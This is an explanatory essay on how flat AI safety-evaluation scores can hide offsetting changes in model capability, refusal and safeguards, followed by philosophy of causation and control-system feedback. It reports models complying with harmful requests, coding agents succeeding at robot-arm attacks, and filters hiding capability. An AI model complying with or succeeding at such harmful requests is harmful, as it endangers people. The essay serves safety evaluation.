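# Offsetting effects in AI safety evaluations: how a flat score can hide real changes

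## What a safety score combines, and how it can stay flat

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model does, or could do, something harmful. The result is often a single number, such as the share of harmful requests that end in working help. That number depends on what the model can do, what it refuses to do, and what the safeguards around it block. Two or more real changes in these can push the score in opposite directions and partly or wholly cancel, which is called *offsetting*. The score can then stay flat even though the model has changed a great deal.

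A model that complies with 50% of harmful requests and succeeds at 40% of those it attempts has a harm rate of 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20. A successor that complies with only 25% but succeeds at 80% of those it attempts has the same harm rate, 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20. An evaluator who looks only at the harm rate would see no change. But if the safeguards failed completely, so that both models attempted every request, the harm rate would be 0.40 for the first model and 0.80 for its successor.

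That last step assumes that a model would succeed as often on the requests it refuses as on those it answers. Let *c* be the compliance rate, *s* the success rate on answered requests and *r* the success rate on refused ones. Without safeguards, the harm rate is *cs* + (1 − *c*)*r*, which reduces to *s* only if *r* = *s*. The successor might refuse mostly the hard requests, in which case 0.80 is too high. But if the first model's rate stays at 0.40, the successor would still be more dangerous without safeguards if it could succeed on more than about 27% of the requests it now refuses.

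### The basic terms

*Capability* is what a model can do when it tries and has good prompting or training for the task. The successor's 80% is a rough measure of it. *Propensity* is how often a model chooses a given behaviour in given circumstances. For example, an office assistant may be able to read a colleague's mail but do so in only two runs out of a hundred. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats the two as things to assess separately, since a dangerous capability does harm only if the system uses it. *PropensityBench* (2025) provides some evidence that they vary separately. It found that models' propensity for unsafe behaviour was largely unrelated to their ratings on LMArena, a common measure of general language ability.

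A *safeguard*, or mitigation, is a measure that blocks or reduces harmful output, such as refusal training or a filter that withholds a finished answer. The *refusal rate* is the share of requests that the model declines, so the successor in the example has a refusal rate of 75% on harmful requests. A measured refusal rate can also include answers that a filter blocked. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 open-ended chemistry and biology queries to each of twelve commercial models. Claude Opus 4.8 gave no compliant content on 18% of them, but only 1% were refusals in words. The other 17% came back empty, which suggests a filter between the model and the user. Such a filter can change quickly without any change in the model.

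The *attack success rate* is the share of attempted attacks or harmful requests that reach the attacker's goal. In the running example it is the harm rate, 0.20. This rate and the refusal rate need not sum to one, because a model can also attempt a harmful task and fail. In *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, Sun and Zhang (2026) tested coding agents in control of a robot arm. They therefore sorted every episode into attack success, refusal or failed attempt, and the three rates sum to one. No agent refused, but GPT-6 Astra's attack success rate rose from 72% at low reasoning effort to 94% at high effort because it failed less often.

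Benchmarks also define attack success differently. ASB, an agent benchmark, counts an attack as successful if the agent calls the harmful tool, even if it also refuses. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) reports that 5–28% of ASB's scored successes include a refusal. Readers can't tell which components a score contains unless evaluators define success. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends that evaluators state whether it means a policy violation, a non-refusal, useful assistance or a completed task.

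To find out what a model could do without its refusals, evaluators need a *helpful-only model*, a version that follows requests without refusing. A helpful-only version of the successor in the example would attempt every request, so evaluators could measure its success on the refused 75% instead of assuming a value for *r*. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that ordinary training may not produce such a version at any stage, because developers may train for refusal and other goals at the same time. Developers then have to make one specifically for the evaluation.

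### Four explanations of a flat score

If a new version of a model gets the same score as the old one, perhaps nothing relevant changed. The test may also have been too noisy to detect a change, the score may already have been at its floor or ceiling, or real changes may have offset each other. In the last three cases there may be *masking*, which means any reason a real change fails to show in a score, including offsetting.

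Three of the four appear in one set of results. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) tested open-weight models from the 2024 Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families. They used accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects as a proxy for capability, and multiplied it by a separate measure of how often each model complied with openly dangerous requests. The rows below compare models of different sizes within a family, all with their safeguards in place.

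| Comparison | Accuracy | Compliance | Product | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B and 1.5B, cyber | 0.34 → 0.41 | 0.73 → 0.58 | 0.25 → 0.24 | Offsetting |
| Qwen 32B and 72B, cyber | 0.61 → 0.63 | 0.21 → 0.21 | 0.13 → 0.13 | Little changed |
| Llama 1B and 405B, biology | 0.57 → 0.85 | 0.02 → 0.03 | 0.01 → 0.03 | Floor |

The two Qwen rows have similar products but quite different values in the preceding columns. In the Llama row, accuracy rises by half, but compliance is so close to zero that the product stays near zero too. A score of 0.01 or 0.03 shows that the safeguards held on these questions, but almost nothing about the model's underlying knowledge.

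The accuracy of 0.34 in the first row is not far above the roughly 25% that guessing alone gets on four-option questions. If we subtract that 25% before multiplying, the product rises from about 0.07 to 0.09 instead of staying level. Both components still moved, in opposite directions, and a 15-point fall in compliance over 516 requests is well outside sampling error. But how completely the two changes cancel depends on which accuracy we treat as zero capability.

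When a score is flat, noise is the easiest explanation to check and the easiest to forget. Sun and Zhang's robot benchmark has 36 tasks. Between low and medium reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra's attack success rate rose from 72% to 75%, a difference of one task. With so few tasks, the sampling error on either figure is around 15 points in each direction, so a real change of ten points could easily go undetected. Success rose in two task categories and fell in the third, but each change was a single task, which is too little evidence to conclude that opposing causes offset each other.

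A score can also stay flat because models are already near its ceiling. Jin and colleagues used a defence score from 0 to 100 to rate how well models hold out against five rounds of rising pressure, and both Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 99.6. That leaves almost no room for one model to score higher than the other. The confidence intervals are narrow, so noise is not the problem.

What further measurement would tell the four apart?

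- For noise, more test items or repeated runs, with a confidence interval on the difference between the versions.
- For a floor or ceiling, a harder or easier test, on which the two versions score somewhere in the middle.
- For offsetting, a separate measurement of each component, on both versions and under the same conditions.
- For no change, the same component measurements, precise enough to show that each difference is smaller than some margin fixed in advance (the job of an equivalence test).

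The last two need the same data. Measuring the total more precisely cannot replace that data, because even a very narrow interval around 0.20 fits two identical models as well as it fits the pair in the running example. The explanations can also occur together. For example, two changes can partly offset each other while noise hides the remaining difference.

### Three arithmetical forms of offsetting

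How two changes cancel depends on how the score puts its components together. There are three common ways.

In a **sum of opposing routes**, an outcome can come about by more than one route, and one route gains what another loses:

*H* = *A* + *B*, which stays flat when Δ*A* = −Δ*B*.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, tested eight agents that operate a smartphone, at moments when the next tap decides whether something goes wrong. For instance, a user asks for a song, and the screen shows a paid subscription. The agent can stop and ask, which is the safe choice, or it can pay. It can also tap somewhere irrelevant, in which case no money is spent, but only because the agent failed to act on what the screen showed. The harmless rate is the sum of the rates of safe choices and such failures. Gemini 3.1 Pro made safe choices 62.0% of the time and failed 27.6%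 of the time, for a harmless rate of 89.6%. The much weaker AutoGLM 9B made safe choices 19.0% of the time and failed 71.5% of the time, for a harmless rate of 90.5%.

Those are two different agents, so the comparison shows equal totals with unequal parts, not a change over time. An experiment in the same study comes closer to a change. Tang and colleagues removed the screenshots from 200 of the test moments. Average failures to act rose from 35.3% to 77.0%, and safe choices fell from about 52% to 19%. The harmless rate, which is the sum of the two, rose by only nine points, from 87% to 96%, so the agents looked safer without screenshots. Some of this cancellation comes from how the rate is calculated. Each moment falls into exactly one class, so when a safe choice turns into a failure to act, it moves from one part of the sum to the other and the harmless rate stays the same.

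In a **product of factors**, harm requires several steps in a row, and one step becomes likelier as another becomes less likely:

*H* = *c* × *s*, which stays flat when *c*₂/*c*₁ = *s*₁/*s*₂.

The running example has this form, since compliance halves while success doubles. Jin and colleagues compute a graded version called expected harm, which multiplies the share of queries that get a compliant answer by the average severity of those answers on a 100-point scale. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered every query with an average severity of 69.60, so its expected harm is also 69.60. DeepSeek-V4-Pro withheld 10.5% of its answers, but the ones it gave were more severe, averaging 77.07, so its expected harm was 68.98. The two models pose about equal risk if one answer of severity 80 does as much damage as two of severity 40. That seems doubtful for weapons instructions, since half a working protocol may be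 useless.

The near-tie also depends on the grader, the language model GPT-4o-mini. It scored GPT models' answers 7.9 points higher than the average of five other judge models, but scored other families' answers only 1.4 to 2.6 points higher. With a different judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo would probably score lower. The models would still reach their totals by opposite routes, but those totals might no longer match.

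In an **average over items or groups**, the score rises in one part of the test and falls in another:

*H* = Σ *w*ᵢ*h*ᵢ, which stays flat when Σ *w*ᵢΔ*h*ᵢ = 0.

Here *h*ᵢ is the result in group *i* and *w*ᵢ is the weight of that group. From Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.8, accuracy on Jin and colleagues' biology questions fell from 84.7% to 78.4%, while accuracy on the chemistry questions rose from 71.2% to 78.6%. Overall accuracy, weighted by the number of questions, was 78.1% for Opus 4.5 and 78.5% for Opus 4.8. The scoring counts an empty reply as a wrong answer, so the fall in biology may come from a stricter filter rather than lost knowledge. Either would be a real change in what a user gets, but the average doesn't show it.

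Whether a safety score stays flat depends on how it weights its categories as well as on how much each category changes. Suppose a new model's harm rate is ten points higher than the old model's in a category of 100 requests and ten points lower in a category of 900. The average harm rate stays flat if the two categories count equally, but falls by eight points if every request counts equally.

### Why the difference matters for a decision

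For some decisions the total is enough. If a company offers a model only through its own service, and the safeguards hold there, then 0.20 is the right forecast of harm for both models in the running example, whatever factors combine to produce it.

The forecasts differ once the safeguards can fail or the model's weights can leak. (The weights are the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who has them can run it without the company's filters and train it to stop refusing.) Bowen and colleagues describe four combinations of dangerous capability and refusal, each of which calls for different precautions. A model with no dangerous capability and strong refusal is probably safe to offer as a service, and even to publish with its weights. A model with no dangerous capability but weak refusal may still be safe to deploy, though the developer needs better safeguards before the next, stronger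 model. A model with dangerous capability and strong refusal may be acceptable as a restricted service, but not with open weights, and the developer has to guard against theft and be very careful about letting customers fine-tune it. A model with dangerous capability and weak refusal needs stronger safeguards before any deployment.

To illustrate the scheme, they treat 60% accuracy on a chemistry test as unacceptably high. In the running example, the first model scores 40%, below that line, so it has a refusal problem. Its successor scores above the line, so it has a security problem. The sensible next step would be to work on refusals for the first model and to protect the weights of the second, but their shared score of 0.20 doesn't indicate which step either model needs.

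Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 have almost the same expected harm in Jin and colleagues' test, 63.93 and 64.06, but they withheld answers in different ways. GPT-5.5 mostly refused in words, while Opus 4.8 mostly withheld answers through silent drops, in which no reply reached the testers. Counting each dropped reply at the model's average severity raises the figures to 77.18 for Opus 4.8 and 66.27 for GPT-5.5. This assumes, as the running example does, that the withheld answers would have been like the others, and nobody outside the company can check that without the dropped text. The grader's preference for GPT models does not explain the gap, since correcting for it would lower GPT-5.5's figure and widen the gap. A customer who gets access through a channel without the filter that drops replies would want the second pair of figures.

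An agent that is harmless only because it lacks skill needs a new safety test whenever its general skill improves. Tang and colleagues warn that a phone agent that does no damage because it cannot find the right button may lose that protection with the next upgrade. A stronger filter does not fix poor judgement that the agent has not yet been able to act on.

Bowen and colleagues argue that evaluations should measure both capability and refusals, even when either alone would support a sound argument for safety, because the results also guide preparation. Refusal tests on a harmless model show whether the safeguards will be ready for a dangerous one, and capability tests on a well-guarded model show how much depends on its safeguards. Their case is strongest when capability and refusals are both rising, because the argument that the model lacks the capability then weakens with each version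 without any visible change in the total score.

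## Causes with two opposing effects

A single cause can both promote and prevent the same outcome. The standard example in philosophy comes from a note by Germund Hesslow in the journal *Philosophy of Science*. Birth control pills produce a chemical in the blood that raises the risk of thrombosis, the formation of clots in the blood vessels. Pregnancy also raises that risk, so the pills lower it by preventing pregnancy.

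Hesslow's note appeared in 1976, though some authors date it to 1974. Rosen's *In Defense of a Probabilistic Theory of Causality* (1978), an early reply to Hesslow, gives 1976. Weinberger's *Path-Specific Effects* gives 1974 in the text and 1976 in the reference list.

### A cause that does not raise the probability of its effect

Some invented numbers show how the two routes can cancel out. Suppose 50% of women who don't take the pill become pregnant, compared with 10% of those who do, and the women are otherwise alike. A woman who neither takes the pill nor becomes pregnant has a thrombosis risk of 2 in 10,000. Pregnancy adds 10 in 10,000 to that risk, and the chemical from the pill adds 4 in 10,000.

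| | Risk if pregnant (per 10,000) | Risk if not pregnant (per 10,000) | Share pregnant | Overall risk (per 10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the pill | 12 | 2 | 50% | 7 |
| With the pill | 16 | 6 | 10% | 7 |

The chemical in the pill causes 4 extra cases per 10,000 women. Pregnancy causes 10 extra cases per 10,000 pregnant women, and the pill cuts the pregnancy rate by 40 percentage points, so it also prevents 4 cases per 10,000 women.

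Hesslow meant the example as an objection to Patrick Suppes's theory of causation. Suppes held that causes raise the probability of their effects, so that *C* can cause *E* only if *P*(*E* | *C*) > *P*(*E* | not-*C*). He also required that the cause come before the effect and that no factor earlier than the cause account for the correlation. Unlike a theory on which causes always bring about their effects, this one allows that smoking causes lung cancer even though many smokers never get it, an example given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation*. In the table, the probability of thrombosis is the same with and without the pill, so on Suppes's theory the pill does not cause thrombosis.

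The real case is even harder for the theory. In *Of Humean Bondage*, Hitchcock (2003) describes women who are fertile, sexually active, under 35, non-smokers and otherwise at low risk. The pill lowers these women's overall probability of thrombosis, even though thrombosis is one of its most worrying side effects. According to a passage Weinberger quotes in *The Red Herring of Probability Raising*, Hesslow doubted that Suppes's theory could survive without probability raising. Rosen replied that the theory did not have the problem. Other philosophers kept probability raising but changed the groups in which they looked for it.

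### Background contexts

Nancy Cartwright made such a change in 1979, in response to a different puzzle. Suppose that smokers mostly live in the country and city pollution causes more lung cancer than smoking does. Smokers may then have less lung cancer overall than non-smokers, even though smoking raises the risk both in the country and in the city. Cartwright therefore required a cause to raise the probability of its effect in every *background context*. A context holds fixed all the other causes of the effect, except those that the cause itself brings about. Without that exception, smoking would not count as a cause if it worked only through tar in the lungs, because it would make no difference once the amount of tar was fixed.

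Ellery Eells used similar contexts but distinguished more causal roles. On his account, a factor can be a positive cause, a negative cause, neutral, or a mixed cause that raises the probability of the effect in some contexts but not in others.

Contexts do help with one version of the pill example. Suppose the pill cuts the chance of pregnancy from 90% to 20% for half the women and from 10% to 0% for the other half. The overall figures are the same as in the table, but the pill now lowers the risk from 11 to 8 among the more fertile women and raises it from 3 to 6 among the less fertile. Eells can call the pill a mixed cause, which is much more informative than "no effect".

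But dividing the women by fertility doesn't separate the pill's two effects within each half. Among the more fertile women, the pill adds 4 cases through the chemical and prevents 7 by preventing pregnancy, but under Eells's account it counts only as a negative cause. The account doesn't allow pregnancy to be held fixed, because pregnancy is an effect of the pill. If all the women have the same chances of pregnancy, as in the table, there is nothing left to divide them by, and the pill counts as neutral.

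Cartwright later argued for holding pregnancy fixed in some women. On Weinberger's reconstruction, these are the women for whom the pill was not what prevented pregnancy. Identifying them requires facts about *singular causation*, meaning what caused what in a particular case. If pregnancy is partly a matter of pure chance, no general property will distinguish these women from the others.

Eells responded with a counterexample involving a telephone. A call makes the phone ring in 90% of cases, and someone then picks it up. In the other 10%, a device sets off the phone at random. In some run of calls, the device could by coincidence set off the phone every time. Under Cartwright's rule, we would hold the ringing fixed because the calls did not cause it, and calling would then seem irrelevant to picking up. Yet in general, calling does make people pick up. Eells concluded that intermediate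 variables should never be held fixed, and he denied that the pill is relevant to thrombosis in two ways in any population. The example counts against Cartwright's rule, but Eells's position leaves no way to say what a drug company should correct in the pill.

### Net and component effects

*A Tale of Two Effects* (Hitchcock, 2001) offered a different answer, that the question "Does the pill cause thrombosis?" is ambiguous because it could refer to either of two kinds of effect. A *component effect* runs along one route, while the *net effect* is the sum of the effects along all routes. The terms come from physics, where gravity pulls a standing person down, the floor pushes up equally hard, and the net force is zero. In the table, the pill has component effects of +4 and −4 and a net effect of zero.

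Whether the net effect or a component effect matters depends on the decision. In Hitchcock's 2003 paper, a woman called Carla, who is quite likely to become pregnant, refuses the pill because it causes thrombosis. If she is one of the more fertile women above, refusing raises her risk from 8 to 11, so she should have considered the net effect. But a manufacturer who has to make a safer pill should consider the component effect, even if the pill prevents thrombosis on balance, because a new formula might remove that effect and still prevent pregnancy.

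The pattern is common. *Routes, Processes, and Chance Lowering Causes* (2004) gives the example of moderate drinking, which can protect the heart by raising "good" cholesterol but can also harm it by raising homocysteine. Separating the overall effect from the effect along each route also helps explain single events. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an assassin gives a king a weak poison that kills 30% of the time, which stops an accomplice from giving him one that kills 70% of the time. The king dies. The assassin lowered the king's chance of death on balance but raised it through the weak poison, which is why it seems right to say that the assassin killed him.

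James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) defines three kinds of cause by the experiments that would reveal them. A *total cause* is a variable that changes the outcome when an experimenter changes it and lets everything else respond. A *direct cause*, relative to a set of variables, changes the outcome when the experimenter changes it and holds all the others in the set fixed. A *contributing cause* is linked to the outcome by a chain of direct causes, and changing it changes the outcome when the experimenter holds everything off that chain fixed at some suitable value.

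In the table, the pill is a contributing cause of thrombosis because it raises the risk from 2 to 6 among women who are not pregnant. It is not a total cause, because the overall risk is 7 with or without the pill. If pregnancy is the only intermediate variable in the set, the pill is also a direct cause. Once the blood chemical is added to the set, the pill is no longer a direct cause, but it is still a contributing one.

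Woodward's definitions explain how the pill can be causally connected to thrombosis even when changing it alone makes no difference. But each definition is either met or not, regardless of how large the effects are, so a pill with effects of +4 and −4 gets the same labels as one with effects of +40 and −40.

### Effects along a path

Weinberger objects that Hitchcock treats net and component effects as separate concepts and never says how one contributes to the other. He builds instead on definitions by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A *path-specific effect* is how much a given change in the cause would change the outcome if only one particular path transmitted the change.

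The effect through the chemical is the change in risk if women took the pill but each had the pregnancy outcome she would have had without it. Half would still be pregnant, so the risk would rise from 7 to 0.50 × 16 + 0.50 × 6 = 11, an effect of +4. The effect through pregnancy is the change in risk if women didn't take the pill but each had the pregnancy outcome it would have produced. Only 10% would be pregnant, so the risk would fall from 7 to 0.10 × 12 + 0.90 × 2 = 3, an effect of −4. Neither calculation requires measuring the chemical or knowing what it is.

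The two effects add up to the net effect here because the chemical adds the same risk whether or not a woman is pregnant. If it instead raised the risk from 12 to 25 in pregnancy and from 2 to 5 otherwise, the overall risk with the pill would still be 7, so the net effect would be zero. But the effect through the chemical would now be +8 and the effect through pregnancy would still be −4, which sum to +4. To get the correct total, the +8 must be added to the effect of preventing pregnancy in women who already have the chemical in their blood, which is −8. Weinberger therefore thinks it misleading to treat path-specific effects as shares of a total, since each is the effect of a particular change from a particular starting point.

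Weinberger also argues that the earlier theorists misdiagnosed the case. Cartwright explained the two-sided effect by hidden differences between women, and Eells rejected it because he saw no such differences in a uniform population. In Weinberger's view, every woman has both routes at once, and the case does not depend on differences between women, chance, or singular causation. A path-specific effect compares a woman's actual situation with one in which only one route responds to the pill. Eells would object that a woman with a different pregnancy outcome belongs to a different population, so the comparison is no longer about the original one. Weinberger replies that the same equations still describe how her body responds, and only what one route transmits has changed.

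*The Red Herring of Probability Raising* traces the mistake to the lack of a general account of confounding, the distortion that arises when, for example, a common cause makes two things correlate. Earlier theorists thought they had to find the special contexts in which a cause raises the probability of its effect. In a modern causal graph, an arrow from the pill to thrombosis has no plus or minus sign. The graph shows how to remove confounding, and the direction and size of the effect then come from the data.

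Weinberger seems right about the women in the table, who are all alike and still have effects of +4 and −4. But a net effect of zero can also arise because a pill helps some women and harms others. Background contexts remain useful for identifying this case, since path-specific averages for the whole population would not show it.

### The faithfulness assumption

All this assumes that the causal graph is known. If the pill and thrombosis are uncorrelated, how would anyone discover that the pill affects thrombosis?

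Methods that infer causes from correlations usually assume that such cancellation does not happen. Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines named this assumption *faithfulness*. It builds on the Markov condition, under which each variable is independent of everything it does not affect, once its direct causes are held fixed. A causal graph and the Markov condition together imply certain independences, and faithfulness is the assumption that the data contain no others. In the pill example, the graph has arrows from the pill to pregnancy, from pregnancy to thrombosis, and from the pill to thrombosis, so it implies no independences. If the pill and thrombosis are nevertheless independent in the data, faithfulness fails.

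The main defence of the assumption is that exact cancellation is infinitely unlikely. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, give a linear example with two routes:

*X*₁ = ε₁

*X*₂ = *a*₁₂*X*₁ + ε₂

*X*₃ = *a*₁₃*X*₁ + *a*₂₃*X*₂ + ε₃

Here *X*₁ could stand for the dose of the pill, *X*₂ for the tendency to become pregnant and *X*₃ for the tendency to thrombosis. The ε terms are independent noise with variance 1. Substituting the second equation into the third gives

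*X*₃ = (*a*₁₃ + *a*₁₂*a*₂₃)*X*₁ + *a*₂₃ε₂ + ε₃,

so the covariance of *X*₁ and *X*₃ is *a*₁₃ + *a*₁₂*a*₂₃, the direct effect plus the indirect one. It is zero only if *a*₁₃ = −*a*₁₂*a*₂₃. With *a*₁₂ = −0.5 and *a*₂₃ = 0.6, for instance, *a*₁₃ has to be exactly 0.3.

If each coefficient can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the possible combinations fill a cube. The combinations that cancel exactly form a curved surface inside it. A surface has no volume, so this set has *measure zero*. If the coefficients come from a smooth probability distribution over the cube, the chance that they cancel exactly is zero.

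The weak point is the assumption that coefficients arise like random draws, which nothing guarantees. Some systems, such as a thermostat, exist to make one influence cancel another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a gene that produces a protein and also suppresses a second gene for the same protein, so the protein is present whether or not the first gene is active. Cartwright has argued that failures of faithfulness are widespread. The encyclopedia treats faithfulness as a rule of method, a form of Ockham's razor, under which researchers should not posit more causal connections than the data require.

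### Near-cancellation and how to find it

Uhler and colleagues point out that researchers with a finite sample cannot tell a very small correlation from zero, so any combination of effects close to the surface can mislead them, even if the effects don't cancel exactly. The layer of such combinations has volume, although the surface itself does not. In the three-variable example, the covariance of *X*₁ and *X*₃ is within 0.1 of zero in about a tenth of the cube. Many of those combinations just have weak effects, but in about a third of them the indirect effect is at least 0.3 in size and a direct effect nearly cancels it.

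Larger graphs have many such surfaces, some of them strongly curved. Uhler and colleagues show that the layers around them can fill a surprisingly large part of the space of coefficients, even in a graph of ten variables that average two neighbours each and with "close to zero" defined as a correlation of at most 0.01. They assume that every combination of coefficients is equally likely, which may not be true of real systems. But the measure-zero argument depends on a similar assumption, so its defenders can hardly dismiss this one without giving a reason.

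Zhang and Spirtes (2012), in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference*, accept that under plain faithfulness no sample size fixed in advance keeps the risk of error low in every case, because a faithful system can be arbitrarily close to an unfaithful one. They show that such a sample size can exist under the stronger assumption that every correlation that the graph does not rule out exceeds some minimum size. That assumption excludes near-cancellation but does not help to detect it. They also discuss a more cautious method, which returns "no conclusion" when certain correlations are too weak.

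A larger sample can reveal a near-cancellation, but measuring the intermediate variable as well requires far fewer observations. If *a*₁₂ = −0.5, *a*₂₃ = 0.6 and *a*₁₃ = 0.31, the net effect is only 0.01. A study would need more than 100,000 observations to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect at the usual 5% significance level. If the study also measures *X*₂ and holds it fixed in the analysis, about 100 observations are enough to detect the direct effect of 0.31. This works only if no unmeasured factor influences both *X*₂ and *X*₃.

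It also requires researchers to know which variable comes first. Uhler and colleagues note that with a known time order the faithfulness problem disappears, because researchers can estimate each arrow directly. Without that order, exact cancellation in the pill example is undetectable, however large the sample. The pill and thrombosis are independent overall but correlated among women with the same pregnancy outcome. A graph in which the pill and thrombosis both cause pregnancy, and neither affects the other, implies the same pattern. A method that assumes faithfulness will choose this graph because it has fewer arrows, although knowing that the thrombosis came after the pregnancy would rule it out.

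Other failures of faithfulness can be detected from the data. *Faithful graphical representations of local independence* (2023) gives a definition from a 2008 paper by Zhang and Spirtes, which calls a failure *detectable* if no other graph is faithful to the observed independences. Ramsey and Spirtes (2012), in *Adjacency-Faithfulness and Conservative Causal Inference*, divide the faithfulness assumption into two parts. *Adjacency-faithfulness* means that two variables joined by an arrow stay correlated whatever else is held fixed. *Orientation-faithfulness* concerns the patterns from which a method infers the direction of the arrows. If adjacency-faithfulness holds, the data can be used to check whether orientation-faithfulness does too. *Reliable Causal Discovery with Improved Exact Search and Weaker Assumptions* (2022) explains that this is possible because any violation leaves a distribution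 that is faithful to no graph. But in the pill example an arrow joins two uncorrelated variables, so adjacency-faithfulness fails and this check doesn't apply.

### A packed glass is still fragile

In philosophy, "masking" usually has a narrower meaning than in safety scores. It concerns *dispositions*, which are tendencies to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. On a simple account, a glass is fragile if it would break when struck. Mark Johnston challenged such accounts in "How to Speak of the Colors" (1992) with the case of a glass protected by packing. The packing *masks* the glass's fragility because it stops the glass from breaking when struck without making it any less fragile.

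A mask leaves the disposition itself unchanged. C. B. Martin described devices, now called *finks*, that add or remove a disposition at the moment of the test. For example, a device might cut the power to a live wire whenever something touches it. The wire is dead at that moment, whereas the packed glass is fragile throughout.

A capability behind a safeguard is like the packed glass. A filter can block every harmful answer without making the model any less able to produce one, and testing the model without the filter is like unpacking the glass. Refusal training fits the comparison less well because it changes the model itself, and philosophers disagree about whether a mask can be part of the object that has the disposition. In practice, a helpful-only version of the model helps settle whether the refusals removed a capability or hid it. If that version can do the task without having been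 taught the skill again, the capability was hidden.

Masking of this kind differs from two effects cancelling. In the pill example both effects occur, since some women get clots from the chemical and others avoid clots that pregnancy would have caused. The packed glass doesn't break at all. If two effects add up to zero, measuring one gives the size of the other. With a complete mask, we can't tell how strong the hidden tendency is, because a thin wine glass and a thick tumbler both survive in enough foam. A safeguard that blocks everything therefore produces a floor effect rather than offsetting.

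If a factory makes its glasses thinner but packs them better, the number of breakages can stay the same, provided the packing doesn't prevent every breakage. The harm rate stayed the same in a similar way when the model complied half as often but succeeded twice as often. The factory's two changes may have separate causes, though. If one person redesigned the glass and another the packing, the factory could undo either change without the other. The pill is harder to fix because both effects come from the same tablet, so the manufacturer has to find a formula that keeps one effect and removes the other.

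## When feedback produces the cancellation

Suppose the glass factory counts its breakages every week, adds packing when the count rises above five in a thousand, and removes some when it falls below. Thinner glass would then lead to more packing, and the count would return to five. Nobody has to work out how much extra packing the thinner glass needs, because the count triggers each correction.

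### Control systems and missing correlations

Kennaway (2013), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, argues that this kind of cancellation is no coincidence in a *control system*, because the system's function is to produce it. A control system keeps some measurable quantity at or near a set value despite other influences on it. A thermostat does this with room temperature, and cruise control does it with a car's speed. Kennaway doesn't count a nail that holds something in place as a control system, because a control system has to use energy to correct for disturbances.

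Kennaway's first example has four variables. In a heated room, *P* is the temperature, the *controlled variable*. *R* is the reference, the temperature on the dial. *O* is the output, the heat from the furnace, and *D* is the disturbance, such as the weather. They follow two equations:

*dO*/*dt* = *k*(*R* − *P*)

*P* = *O* + *D*

The output rises while *P* is below the reference and falls while *P* is above it. The gain *k* sets how fast the output responds. If the reference is 0 and the disturbance settles at 3, the output moves to −3 and *P* returns to 0.

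Kennaway simulated this system for 1,000 seconds with a reference of 0 and a gain of 100, so the controller needed about a hundredth of a second to correct an error. The disturbance varied randomly but smoothly, on a timescale of about a second.

| Pair | Causal link | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| *O* and *P* | Direct, in both directions | 0.002 |
| *D* and *P* | Direct | 0.043 |
| *D* and *O* | Only through *P* | −0.999 |

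Kennaway treats correlations below about 0.05 as indistinguishable from zero in these simulations. The variables with a direct link are uncorrelated by that standard, while the two without a direct link are almost perfectly correlated.

The same pattern would appear in a house with a thermostat. In a cold week the furnace burns more fuel and the rooms stay at 20 °C. Neither fuel use nor the weather correlates with the indoor temperature, so someone might conclude that neither the furnace nor the weather affects it. The only strong correlation is between the weather and fuel use, even though the thermostat has no outdoor sensor.

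### Why the cancellation is robust

All three correlations follow from the equations. With a reference of 0, *P* equals −(1/*k*) *dO*/*dt*, so it is proportional to the rate at which the output changes. Kennaway proves that a quantity that stays within bounds has no correlation with its own rate of change over a long run. The covariance of *O* and *P* is therefore zero. Since *O* = *P* − *D*, it follows that

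cov(*P*, *D*) = var(*P*), and so corr(*P*, *D*) = σ(*P*)/σ(*D*).

In the simulation, the disturbance varied 23.2 times as much as the controlled variable, so the correlation between *D* and *P* is 1/23.2, or 0.043, as in the table. The same steps give a correlation between *O* and *D* of −√(1 − 1/23.2²), or −0.999. The small correlation between *D* and *P* measures how imperfect the control is, and a higher gain makes it smaller.

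In the linear version of the pill example, the direct effect had to be exactly 0.3 to cancel the indirect one. A controller doesn't depend on such a coincidence, because its output adjusts to offset the disturbance. If the disturbance had twice as strong an effect on *P*, the output would settle at −2*D*. The controller cancels a constant disturbance at every positive gain, so the usual defence of the faithfulness assumption, that exact cancellation is infinitely unlikely, fails here.

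The cancellation depends on how fast the controller responds relative to the disturbance. Kennaway also ran the examples with a gain of 1 and a disturbance that varied over a tenth of a second, ten times faster than the controller could respond, and the correlations were completely different. In the first example, the output has little time to react, so most of the disturbance reaches *P*.

An experiment can detect a controller that doesn't show up in correlations. In the Test for the Controlled Variable, which Kennaway takes from the psychologist William Powers, the experimenter applies a disturbance that ought to change *P*. If *P* hardly moves, something may be counteracting the disturbance, and the experimenter looks for another variable that changes in the opposite direction. The disturbance must be small and slow enough for the controller to counteract.

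Kennaway supports the argument with proofs and simulations of very simple systems, and leaves open how much the problem affects real data. But the argument applies wherever something measures the outcome and something corrects it.

### Release thresholds as set points

Both conditions could hold when a company prepares a model for release. Suppose its policy allows release only if the harm rate with safeguards is at most 0.20. The company tests a candidate, adds refusal training or tightens a filter if the rate is too high, and tests again. The harm rate is then the controlled variable, the threshold is the reference, growing capability is the disturbance, and safeguard effort is the output.

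In this invented series, the first and third releases are the two models from the running example.

| Release | Success on attempted requests | Harm rate with the previous release's safeguards | Compliance after adjustment | Harm rate at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | – | 50% | 0.20 |
| Second | 50% | 0.25 | 40% | 0.20 |
| Third | 80% | 0.32 | 25% | 0.20 |

A reader who sees only the last column sees three identical scores. Correcting each model until it passed was enough to produce them, even if the developer never aimed for a flat series.

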